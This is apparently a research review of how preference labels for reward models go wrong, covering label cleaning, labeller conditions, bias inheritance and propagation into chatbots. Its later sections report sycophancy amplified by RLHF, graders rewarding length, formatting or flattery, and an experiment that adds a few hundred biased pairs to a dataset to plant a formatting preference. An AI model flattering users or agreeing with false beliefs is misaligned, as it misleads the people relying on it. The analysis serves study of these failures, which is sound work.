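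Brunello and colleagues tested a version that needs no training. They prompted a language model to mark each logic translation as right, wrong or uncertain, and to propose a correction where needed. A reviewer would then check the uncertain items first, then the rejected ones, then the accepted ones. With a simulated reviewer who never made mistakes, one dataset reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had checked 20% of its items. Reaching the same accuracy by reviewing the original data in random order would have required checking 76%.

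Reviewing items in a better order explains only part of that saving. The original answers were 57.5% correct, so perfect review of 20% of the items could have raised accuracy to 77.5% at most. The rest came from the model's own corrections, which the method adopts before anyone reviews them. That works for logic problems, which a capable model can often solve itself, but the model has much less evidence for correcting a label about tone or tact. When the researchers ran the method on a dataset with no known errors, it worsened up to 5% of the answers. They advise trying it on a small set of verified items before using it on new data.

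### Weak prompts and uninformative pairs

A correctly labelled pair adds little to training once the grader can easily tell the responses apart, as it soon can when one is excellent and the other is gibberish. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss gradient with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of only 0.007 when the chosen response leads by 5 points, compared with 0.38 when it leads by half a point. The score gap can therefore be used for a rough first sort of the data. A large gap in favour of the rejected response suggests a doubtful label, and a large gap in favour of the chosen one suggests an uninformative pair. A gap near zero is ambiguous, because the pair may capture a subtle, useful difference in quality or have a label that is close to random.

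Sometimes the prompt is at fault. If a user asks for product descriptions without naming any products, every response will be generic or made up, and labellers have no good basis for choosing. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) looks for such prompts by having a model answer each one twice and scoring both answers with a reward model. If the lower score falls below a threshold, a language model rates the prompt on criteria such as clarity, completeness and answerability, explains what is wrong and rewrites it. The process repeats up to three times.

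Rewriting prompts worked better than deleting weak examples. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers, a model trained on the original data had a length-corrected win rate of 11.9%. Deleting weak examples lowered it to 9.0%, while rewriting the prompts raised it to 18.8%. Lee and colleagues found that better prompts improve both the best and the worst responses a model gives. The chosen response is then a better example to learn from, and the rejected one is no longer so bad that the comparison is trivial. Deleting a prompt brings neither benefit and shrinks the dataset.

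The approach has drawbacks for a company that relies on human labels. A rewritten prompt needs new responses, so the old label no longer applies. Lee and colleagues used a reward model to supply the new labels, but a company that wants human judgement would have to pay for it again. They set the threshold at about the top 30% of initial scores, so most prompts would have qualified for rewriting. In a human check, only 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original intent. Real users will also keep sending vague prompts, and a grader trained only on clear ones may not learn to reward a response that sensibly asks what the user meant.

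### Removing labels or flipping them

Once a method flags a label as doubtful, a developer without the budget to relabel it can delete the pair or swap the chosen and rejected responses. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested both options in a comparison of 13 cleaning methods. They cleaned four public datasets with each method, trained the same Llama 3 model on the original and cleaned versions, and compared the resulting chatbots.

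The most consistent method was a majority vote among six public reward models. The researchers removed a pair if more than half of the models scored the rejected response higher. On all four datasets, the chatbot trained on the remaining pairs got the highest average score from a separate reward model. Using GPT-4o as the only judge improved the score on three datasets but lowered it on HelpSteer2, from 6.5 to 5.7.

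Yeh and Li's simpler explanation for why the vote works better than a single judge is that different models' biases partly cancel out. They also suggest that the vote is better at removing pairs in which both responses are bad. A single judge has to pick one, so it keeps about half of these pairs by luck, while six models tend to split. This can't be the whole explanation, because if all six voted at random, four or more would reject the label only 34% of the time, and the vote would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge.

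Removing pairs generally worked better than flipping them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the chatbot scored 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 when the pairs that the majority rejected were removed, and 3.2 when those pairs were flipped. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 flagged and 50 kept pairs from HelpSteer2. Many of the flagged pairs had weak prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Flipping the label doesn't fix a weak prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

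Liu and colleagues, however, raised their best grader's average from 85.8 to 88.6 by adding flipped pairs from their discarded data. Their process had more human guidance, so the discarded labels may more often have been backwards. They were also training a grader, which only has to rank two responses. A chatbot trained on a flipped pair learns to produce the response now labelled better, which does harm if both are bad.

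Some of the results are hard to explain. For example, removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected cut the score on PKU-SafeRLHF to 3.3, even though this should have been the cautious option. Yeh and Li also had no verified labels, so they could not measure how many flagged labels were wrong or how many wrong labels each method missed.

### Why unflagged labels need random checks

A company can measure both by having reviewers check a random sample of the labels its grader did not flag. Suppose the grader flags 1,000 of 10,000 labels. Of the flagged labels, 40% are wrong, as are 5% of the other 9,000.

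| | Labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 850 |

If reviewers check only the flagged labels, they find and correct 400 errors, compared with about 85 if they checked 1,000 labels at random. But they miss 450 errors, more than half the total, and they can't tell from their results that those errors exist.

If the company checked a random sample of 300 unflagged labels, it would find about 15 errors. That would put the error rate at 5%, plus or minus about 2.5 points, so between 225 and 675 errors probably remain. The company could also look for a pattern in the 15 errors, such as a type of question on which the grader too often accepts wrong labels.

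Random checks matter even more if the developer retrains the grader on the reviewers' verdicts. If the training data contains only verdicts on flagged labels, 40% of the labels in it are wrong, compared with 8.5% of all labels. It also contains none of the errors the grader missed, so the grader will probably keep missing them. Adding the 300 random verdicts fixes both problems if the developer gives each one 30 times the weight of a verdict on a flagged label, because each represents 30 unflagged labels.

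### Feedback to labellers

Labellers can also improve if someone tells them what they are getting wrong. According to its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta analysed the quality of the labels it collected and used the results to give labellers systematic feedback. The same year, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs to people reviewing code written by ChatGPT. Reviewers who had its help outperformed those without it about 60% of the time. CriticGPT also reported some bugs that didn't exist, and OpenAI warned that these false reports could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

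*Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in labelling, citing a study in which people were less accurate when a language model suggested a wrong label, because they may have accepted it uncritically.

Overall accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose the grader is right on 90% of pairs, and a labeller working alone is right on 80%, regardless of whether the grader is right. If the labeller accepts every suggestion, accuracy rises to 90%. But in 1,000 pairs the grader makes 100 mistakes, and the labeller working alone would have contradicted about 80 of them. The company loses those 80 labels, which were its best evidence of where the grader fails. A safer procedure is to record the labeller's own choice first, then show the suggestion and record any change. The company can also withhold suggestions on a random share of pairs to see how much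 the suggestions influence labellers.

If the grader's scores affect pay or access to work, labellers may also learn to predict which answer it will score higher instead of judging quality themselves. A labeller who keeps losing points for choosing the plain, correct sourdough answer will start choosing the one with headings. Agreement between labellers and grader then rises even though the labels are no better. Thomas and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that high agreement between a person and a language model may only mean that the person has adapted to the model. How often this happens in commercial labelling is unknown, but the incentive exists wherever labellers can see or guess the score. Feedback based on reference labels, with the evidence for the right answer, is better for labellers to learn from.

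### What labellers say about the work

Low scores can also be the company's fault. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. Some interviewees who rated AI responses were frustrated that they couldn't give nuanced feedback that might improve the product.

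The organisers, one of which is a union campaigning on these issues, recruited people through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. But a company can test for the same problems in its own data. If accuracy rises when labellers get more time or clearer instructions, the original reliability scores partly reflected working conditions.

Workers also describe decisions made about them without a useful explanation. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises a WIRED report on contractors who rated Google's AI products, many of them through GlobalLogic. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked why he had lost his job and heard that it was a "ramp-down on the project — whatever that means". A labeller who gets an answer like that can't tell whether the quality of their work played any part.

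The same WIRED report, in a passage quoted on Slashdot, describes internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a Google system to rate responses automatically, with the aim of replacing the raters. Google told Goreja's source that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. In a separate statement to the Guardian, reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, Google said that raters' scores help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The scores could still have an indirect effect, for example through a grader trained on them.

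In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 36% of labellers believed they were training AI to do their own jobs. Labellers who expect to be replaced have less reason to take care over difficult cases or to point out the grader's mistakes.

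## How a labeller's bias becomes the grader's bias

Because a grader learns to predict what labellers choose, it also learns their consistent biases. In simple cases, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the size of the inherited bias.

### Why more labels don't help

Suppose labellers judge many pairs of equally good responses and pick the longer one 60% of the time. Neither response is better, so the correct score gap is zero. But if the grader gives the longer response a probability of p, its average loss on these pairs is

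−0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The training loss is smallest when p is 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the grader learns to add about 0.41 points for length. With 100 labels, the estimated gap has a margin of error of about 0.40, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. With 10,000 labels, the margin shrinks to 0.04, but the estimate still centres on the same wrong value.

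The bonus can also put a worse response first, as with the tidy layout in the sourdough example. If the bonus is the same everywhere, the grader gets the order wrong whenever unbiased labellers would choose the shorter response between 50% and 60% of the time. When they would choose it more than 60% of the time, the grader still ranks it first, but by too small a margin.

Noise, by contrast, shrinks a gap without reversing it. Suppose attentive labellers choose the better response 80% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.39. If one label in five is a coin flip instead, the better response's share falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%, and the gap shrinks to 1.05.

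Experiments with random labels are consistent with this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a grader trained with 25% random labels scored 80.4% on RewardBench, competitive with one trained on clean labels. A grader trained with 75% random labels still scored 72.2%, while one trained entirely on random labels scored 53.2%, close to guessing.

### Why the labels can't reveal the bias

Real labellers can favour length more strongly than in this example. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) examined pairs from MultiPref in which one response had at least one and a half times as many words as the other. The longer response won about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.99. Responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, had almost the same advantage.

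Not all of that is bias, because the longer answer is sometimes better. The labels fit equally well whether length adds 0.99 points of real quality and the labellers are unbiased, length adds nothing and their bias is 0.99, or the 0.99 is split between quality and bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, if enough shared comparisons link the labellers, their choices determine how much more one labeller favours length than another, but not how biased they are on average.

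Separating bias from quality therefore takes evidence from outside the labels. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got this evidence by changing the responses. They had 51 lawyers judge AI-written legal work generated at three levels of quality. In direct comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-quality version 67% of the time, but that version also tended to be longer. The researchers then rewrote the lower-quality versions to reverse which version in each pair was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs.

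Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better work. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better version as much as being shorter hurts it. They caution that the preference for length may not be bias, because careful legal work covers unusual cases and may need more words to do so. Either way, training on the original choices would have strongly encouraged a grader to reward length.

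### How filtering can strengthen a bias

Suppose the grader with the 0.41-point length bonus filters 1,000 labels on equally good pairs, keeping only those to which it assigns a probability above 50%. It assigns 60% to each of the 600 choices of the longer response and 40% to each of the 400 choices of the shorter one. The filter keeps the 600 and discards the 400, so the share favouring length rises from 60% to 100%. When a new grader is trained on those labels, widening the score gap between longer and shorter responses always lowers its loss, so the gap has no stable value.

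The effect on other pairs depends on how much the responses differ in quality. The table shows the share of labels that favour the longer response.

| Quality of the two responses | Unbiased labellers | Biased labellers | Biased labels after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| Shorter one slightly better | 45% | 55% | 100% |
| Shorter one clearly better | 20% | 27% | 0% |

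The filter removes labels that wrongly favour length when the shorter response is clearly better, but when the choice is close, it removes labels that could have corrected the bias. A benchmark of only pairs with clear differences would show only the improvement.

Liu and colleagues argue that the filter behind Skywork-Reward-V2 resolves conflicting preferences instead of amplifying them. They report 86% agreement with human judgement on the labels the filter kept and 92% on those it flipped. This is good evidence that the filter removes mistakes, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias, since people who like long answers would also agree with labels that favour long answers. The second grader, trained only on human-verified labels, is a better safeguard, but it protects only against biases that the verification removed.

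In early experiments, Liu and colleagues also noticed that graders trained on a mixture of opposing preferences tended to learn surface features such as text format. They left this out of their main results because they hadn't studied it enough. The graders may do this because, when labels conflict about substance, a small but consistent preference for a format is the easiest pattern left to learn.

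### How little biased data it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis* (ACL 2025), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured how many biased labels it takes to make a grader favour bold text or lists. They deleted every example containing the format being tested from a public preference dataset. They then added a few pairs of responses that were identical except for that format, always labelling the formatted version as better.

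They tested the resulting graders on 200 pairs for each format. The two responses in each pair again differed only in format, so an unbiased grader should have scored the formatted version higher about half the time.

| Biased pairs added to the training data | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
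| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. So few labels can have such an effect because they all point the same way and nothing in the remaining data contradicts them, whereas random labels partly cancel one another and are also contradicted by the correct ones.

The 88% measures how consistently the grader favours bold text, but not how strongly. When two responses are otherwise identical, even a 0.01-point bonus for bold text decides the order. The experiment therefore doesn't show that bold text would outweigh a factual error.

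A grader can learn a bias even when nobody adds biased pairs on purpose. Zhang and colleagues also tested FsfairX, a public reward model trained on several existing datasets. Bold text appeared in only 2.4% of the preferred responses in that data and 1.7% of the rejected ones, yet FsfairX scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of the test pairs. Some of that preference may come from pretraining.

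### What graders memorise from real datasets

Verhoeven and colleagues studied what reward models memorise, looking for similar patterns without adding any. They used two datasets in which people chat with models and judge the responses, PRISM (about 58,000 preference pairs) and the English part of Community Alignment (137,000). For each dataset, they trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets, with every pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five.

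They then measured how much the grader depended on having seen each pair. Suppose it gives the labeller's choice an average probability of 0.9 when the pair was in its training data and 0.3 when it wasn't. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.6, which means the grader learned this choice as an exception. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, the grader can predict the choice almost as well from other pairs, so the score is only 0.05.

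The scores show which general rules the graders learned. When labellers chose the longer, more complex response, the graders could usually predict that choice without having seen the pair in training, but they tended to have to memorise choices of the shorter response. They could also usually predict choices of responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorise choices of refusals. A grader has no memorised exceptions for new responses, so it applies the general rule to them. A preference that labellers often made exceptions to can therefore become more rigid in the grader.

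In PRISM, memorisation depended most on which models had written the two responses. The first answers in its conversations came from 21 different models. The graders were not given the models' names, but could detect their styles. They gave high scores to the models that people tended to like, and had to memorise cases where people preferred a response from a less popular model. A model's style is a reasonable clue to quality on average, but relying on it is a shortcut that penalises a generally weak model when it gives the best answer. Community Alignment used a single model for all its responses, so graders trained on it could not learn this shortcut.

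In Community Alignment, by contrast, graders were much worse at predicting the choices of people with at most a secondary education, unless those people's labels were in the training data. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less formal education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The training data didn't include education, so they conclude that the graders memorised this trait through people's prompts and preferences.

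That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers always left out all of a person's labels together, so the result shows that graders predicted these people's choices poorly until they had trained on labels from the same individuals. It doesn't show that the graders had learned to recognise someone's education or recruitment wave. Noisier labels would produce the same pattern, because a grader can memorise random choices but can't predict them. The people in the second wave may also have had different tastes or received different instructions. Testing whether a grader recognises a group would require changing clues to the group in the prompt while keeping the responses the same, then checking whether the scores change.

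To study memorisation, the researchers trained their graders for longer than was best for accuracy. A version about three times as large gave similar results. The study measures associations, so it can't show which features caused a grader's scores.

### From the grader to the chatbot

Once a grader has a bias, reinforcement learning can magnify it. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of producing one response instead of another by

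exp(score gap / w)

where w is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to write a short answer and an equally good long one, and the grader gives the long one 0.41 points more. If w is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 58, so the chatbot writes the long answer 98% of the time. A 60% preference among labellers has become an almost fixed habit. Actual training may stop well short of this ideal, but the direction is the same.

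Ferrara and colleagues produced a similar effect in a simulation. They signed each response with a name and created 60 artificial labellers who on average favoured names associated with women. The average bias was about 1.0 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which means choosing the response signed with a woman's name roughly 73% of the time when the responses were otherwise equal. They then trained chatbots on the labels with DPO, in which the grader is implicit. The smaller chatbot's probability of signing with a woman's name rose from about 50% to 96%.

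Overall, the labellers also favoured names associated with Black Americans, but a third had the opposite preference. This reduced the advantage of those names from 1.13 to 0.70, though the chatbot still came to use them 99% of the time. A more varied group of labellers may therefore weaken a bias in the labels without changing the chatbot's behaviour much.

Training the same small chatbot with DPO on the real MultiPref labels made its answers 96 tokens longer, an increase of about a third. The labellers preferred Markdown as strongly as they preferred length, but the chatbot's use of Markdown hardly changed. The implicit grader still predicted labellers' choices 6.6 percentage points more accurately when the responses differed in formatting than when they didn't, which suggests that it had learned the preference. A developer therefore can't conclude that a grader is free of a bias just because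 the chatbot's behaviour hasn't changed.

### When labeller bias increases sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when a bias towards agreement makes a chatbot more sycophantic. They consider prompts that imply a false belief, where the chatbot can either agree with the user or correct them.

For a given set of scores, training makes a chatbot agree with false beliefs more often exactly when the average of exp(score / w) is higher for agreeing responses than for corrections, where w is the weight of the penalty for changing the chatbot. If the penalty is so heavy that training changes the chatbot only slightly, comparing the average scores is enough. A chatbot that almost never agreed with false beliefs before training will change little, even if the grader favours agreement.

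They then trace the scores back to the labels. For every pair of an agreeing response and a correction, they convert the share of labellers who prefer the agreeing response into a Bradley–Terry gap. They average these gaps, giving more weight to responses that the original chatbot is more likely to produce. If the average is positive, the grader scores agreement higher on average, and light training makes the chatbot more sycophantic, whereas a negative average means light training makes it less so.

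A majority preference for agreement is not enough to make the average positive. Suppose the chatbot has ten equally likely ways to agree. For nine of them, 60% of labellers prefer the agreeing response to the correction. The tenth is so dangerous that only 1% do. Overall, labellers choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average gap is

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09

Light training would therefore make this chatbot slightly less sycophantic, but stronger training on the same labels can make it more sycophantic. If it originally agrees half the time and the penalty weight is only 1, agreement rises to 57%, because training nearly eliminates the dangerous response while the other nine still score higher than the correction.

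The proof that links labels to behaviour assumes unlimited labels, a grader that can fit them exactly, preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and light training that reaches its ideal result. Shapira and colleagues also show that the conclusion still holds when the grader has some error. For example, if the grader's probabilities are off by 0.02 on average, and all the probabilities involved lie between 0.1 and 0.9, an average gap above 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22 still guarantees that the grader favours agreement.

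Researchers tested part of this argument on public reward models. For each factual question with a mistaken user belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the grader favoured agreement and less common on the rest. This supports the argument about what happens after a grader has learned its scores, but the experiment didn't trace those scores back to particular labellers.

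Balancing the two sides of a debate in the training prompts doesn't prevent this bias, because labellers can favour responses that agree with whichever side the user takes. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may hold the mistaken belief it expresses. That concern would apply to thumbs-up clicks like those involved in GPT-4o's sycophancy.

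### Could shared strain bias the labels?

As part of their stress hypothesis, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressed labellers favour responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally over those that move on sooner to advice. The stress might carry over from reviewing violent or abusive material, or come from distressing conversations that labellers encounter while comparing responses.

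In one illustration, 20% of labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the validating response. This raises that response's overall share by three points, for example from 50% to 53%, and adds 0.12 to the score gap between the two responses. With a penalty weight of 0.1, ideal training would shift even odds to about 3.3 to 1 in favour of the validating response.

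Agreement checks would miss such a shift, as they miss any shared bias. Shared conditions can also reduce how much information labellers provide. In another of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and together provide only as much independent information as about 48 people.

All these figures are hypothetical. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest testing this by comparing responses to different kinds of prompt. Strain should increase validation mainly in conversations about distress, loneliness or loss, while general training towards a warm tone should affect neutral questions too.

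They also predict that labellers' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material, but only companies have the records needed to check. If preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. A company could also show labellers some pairs at both the beginning and end of a long assignment. Repeats a few minutes apart would probably miss the change, because the labeller would be under the same strain both times.

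## Telling labeller bias apart from other sources of bias

Suppose a company finds that its grader gives long answers an extra 0.4 points. Labellers who like long answers would cause this, but so would several other things. If the company wrongly blames the labellers, it could spend months retraining them without changing the grader.

### Four other sources

The first alternative to labeller bias is the base model, the language model that developers turned into the grader. Before training on any labels, it assigns higher probability to some kinds of text than to others. Suppose this leads a new grader to add a 0.6-point bonus to the longer of two responses, while its labellers don't care about length. When the responses are equally good, the grader gives the longer one a 65% chance of winning, but labellers choose it only 50% of the time. Training reduces the bonus at a rate proportional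 to this 15-point difference. Once the bonus has fallen to 0.2, the difference is only 5 points, so the rest of the bonus shrinks more slowly and training may end before it is gone.

The labels may also come from machines. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used training set of 81,973 preference pairs and lists people as the labellers of only 13,930 (17%). For 6,709 of those, a rule picked the winner, favouring refusals for harmful requests and answers for harmless ones, so people rated quality in only about 9% of all pairs. GPT-4 labelled 8,504 pairs, and ArmoRM, another reward model, labelled the other 59,539. ArmoRM often scored responses from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a possible rating bias. A grader trained on these pairs will learn ArmoRM's preferences along with any human ones.

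Machine labellers can have biases that people lack. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, GPT-4o tended to prefer whichever response came later, while people showed no significant preference for either position. GPT-4o and people both favoured the longer response when it was moderately longer, but people tended to prefer the shorter one when the gap was very large. None of these tendencies was strong.

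Even perfect labellers can produce a biased grader if the responses are badly chosen. Suppose labellers always pick the correct answer, but the responses come from two models, and the stronger model also uses more headings. When only one response in a pair has headings, that response is correct, and therefore wins, 80% of the time. A grader that can't check the facts does best by giving headings a bonus of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points. Wang and colleagues criticise RewardBench for a similar flaw, because taking responses from different models can make style a clue to the right answer. They prefer a newer benchmark that takes good responses from one model and creates the bad ones by inserting errors, sometimes changing a single word.

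The choice of prompts can also bias a grader. About half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled are mathematics problems, where numbered steps often help. A grader trained on these pairs could learn to prefer numbered steps even for questions where they don't help.

The last alternative to labeller bias is the training method. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes seven language models trained with DPO on people's ratings of toxicity. Training on every individual rating lowered the models' toxicity scores by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the majority's rating and 0.039 for unanimous ratings only. Raters disagreed about most responses, so a smaller training set probably explains part of the difference between 0.158 and 0.039. But the same people's judgements produced different models depending on how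 the researchers combined the ratings.

### Where graders and people disagree

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared graders with people on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It tested four reward models, all trained on the second version of the Skywork data, and three LLM judges.

For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original answer, because any rewriting changes the wording a little and both of these versions had been rewritten.

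Three people judged each pair. Most were crowd workers, but Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness questions themselves because those required knowledge of language-processing research. They calculated how often each grader preferred the version with more of the feature, and how often it disagreed with the majority of the three people. They call this disagreement rate miscalibration.

On average, the graders preferred the altered version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with people in about 40%. The features differed a great deal:

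| Feature | Reward models preferred the altered version | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The LLM judges were much more sycophantic than the reward models. They preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time.

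The 40% probably overstates the graders' errors, because people's verdicts were unreliable too. On length, the reported agreement implies that all three people made the same choice in only about 16% of the pairs that had a majority, close to the 14% expected if they had picked at random between the two responses and a tie. Even a perfect grader would often disagree with such verdicts. The overall preference rates are better evidence, because people's rate for the longer version was 34%, and random choices would have put it near 50%.

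The paper prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received the flattery instruction in the structure test, that test needs to be redone.

The researchers also measured how each feature correlated with choices. On average, the correlation was slightly negative for people's choices (−0.12) and positive for those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

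Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that graders learn small imbalances in human preference data and amplify them. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs from the Skywork data, when only one response was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They describe these as the choices of human annotators, but machines labelled more than 80% of the pairs in the Skywork data, so the 65.5% probably reflects the reward model ArmoRM's scores more than human judgment. The −0.12 correlation with human preference is not direct evidence of what the original labellers liked either, because new recruits judged the altered pairs.

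The training labels don't seem to explain the reward models' preference for longer answers at all. Length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new judges' choices, and those judges mostly preferred the shorter version, while the reward models preferred the longer one. That preference could come from the reward models' base models, from something that tends to accompany length in the training pairs, or from the rewriting, because it is hard to lengthen an answer without changing anything else. Retraining on altered pairs weakened the preference, but that doesn't show where it came from.

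### Values inherited from the base model

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) listed the base model's influence on reward models as an open question. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this influence on ten leading open reward models, six built from Meta's Llama models and four from Google's Gemma models.

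They gave each reward model 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking about the best thing and half about the worst. The reward models scored single words as answers, and the researchers sorted the words using a dictionary from psychology. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

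Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The difference was moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, which suggests the models weren't just giving high scores to familiar words.

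The base models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words, even in their pretrained versions. To find the words on which two language models differ most, Christian and colleagues calculated a score for each word:

½(p + q) × ln(q/p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives the word as its answer, and q the probability that Llama does. Apart from scale and a constant, ln(q/p) is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under ideal training. The first part of the formula keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the results. If Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and Llama gives it 0.1, the score is 0.35 × (−1.79) = −0.63. The researchers compared three Gemma models with seven Llama models, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons.

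To rule out differences in training data, they then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference in values shrank during roughly the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With pairs from another collection, more data led to a smaller final difference. They estimate that overcoming the difference takes about 100,000 pairs or more.

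More data was not always enough. A reward model built from Qwen, a Chinese language model, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the researchers could not close the gap even with more than 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values.

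The labels can't explain a difference between two graders trained on the same labels, so these experiments are strong evidence that graders inherit preferences from their base models. However, neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer, and the training experiments used small models and one-word answers. These experiments don't show how much of a grader's preference for long or vague responses comes from its base model.

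More than 70% of the Skywork labels came from ArmoRM, which is built from Llama, so the labels aren't neutral between the two families either. Training on them may have replaced some of Gemma's preferences with those of a Llama-based grader.

### Experiments that separate the sources

Three designs can help identify where a bias comes from.

| Design | What it tests | Done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Same labels, different base models | Whether the base model contributes | Yes, for values, accuracy and preference for a model's own family |
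| Same base model and pairs, different labellers | Whether the labellers contribute | Partly |
| People relabel disputed pairs | Whether the grader or the label is wrong | Only in small samples |

*RewardBench 2* (2025) used the first design, as Christian and colleagues did. It trained 120 reward models from different base models, mainly on two collections of preference pairs, and used them to rank eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. This held among the reward models trained on each collection, so a difference in labels can't explain it.

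In the same experiments, whether the data or the base model mattered more depended on the task. Among the smaller models, switching between the two collections changed the score for spotting factual errors by 8.5 to 12.9 points, depending on the base model. Switching base models with the same collection changed it by at most 6.3 points. In mathematics, the base model could matter more, with switching base models changing the score by up to 13.7 points, compared with up to 7.1 for switching collections. But the collections had different prompts and responses as well as different labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

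*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) has a similar limitation. It compared reward models' preferences with the opinions of different social groups, and found that agreement depended more on the choice of reward model than on the choice of group. Public reward models can differ in base model, data and training method all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these was responsible.

Ali and colleagues came closest to the second design. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses, then trained the same seven language models separately on different groups' ratings. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness when trained on liberal rather than conservative participants' ratings, and 0.046 higher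 when trained on White rather than Black participants' ratings. These effects are smaller than the 0.084 difference between training on every rating and training on the majority's.

The experiment shows that who labels the data can change the result, but it isn't a clean test of graders. The researchers trained chatbots, in which the grader is only implicit, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. Each participant also rated only five responses, so the groups didn't rate exactly the same set. NVIDIA's comparison of its two labelling vendors has the same weakness because the vendors labelled different pairs.

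*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) had doctoral students relabel 50 RewardBench questions, sampled from those that its ten best reward models most often got wrong. The majority agreed with the benchmark's answer 98% of the time, so the errors were nearly always the reward models'. But these were test labels, so the result doesn't show whether the models learned those errors from their training labels.

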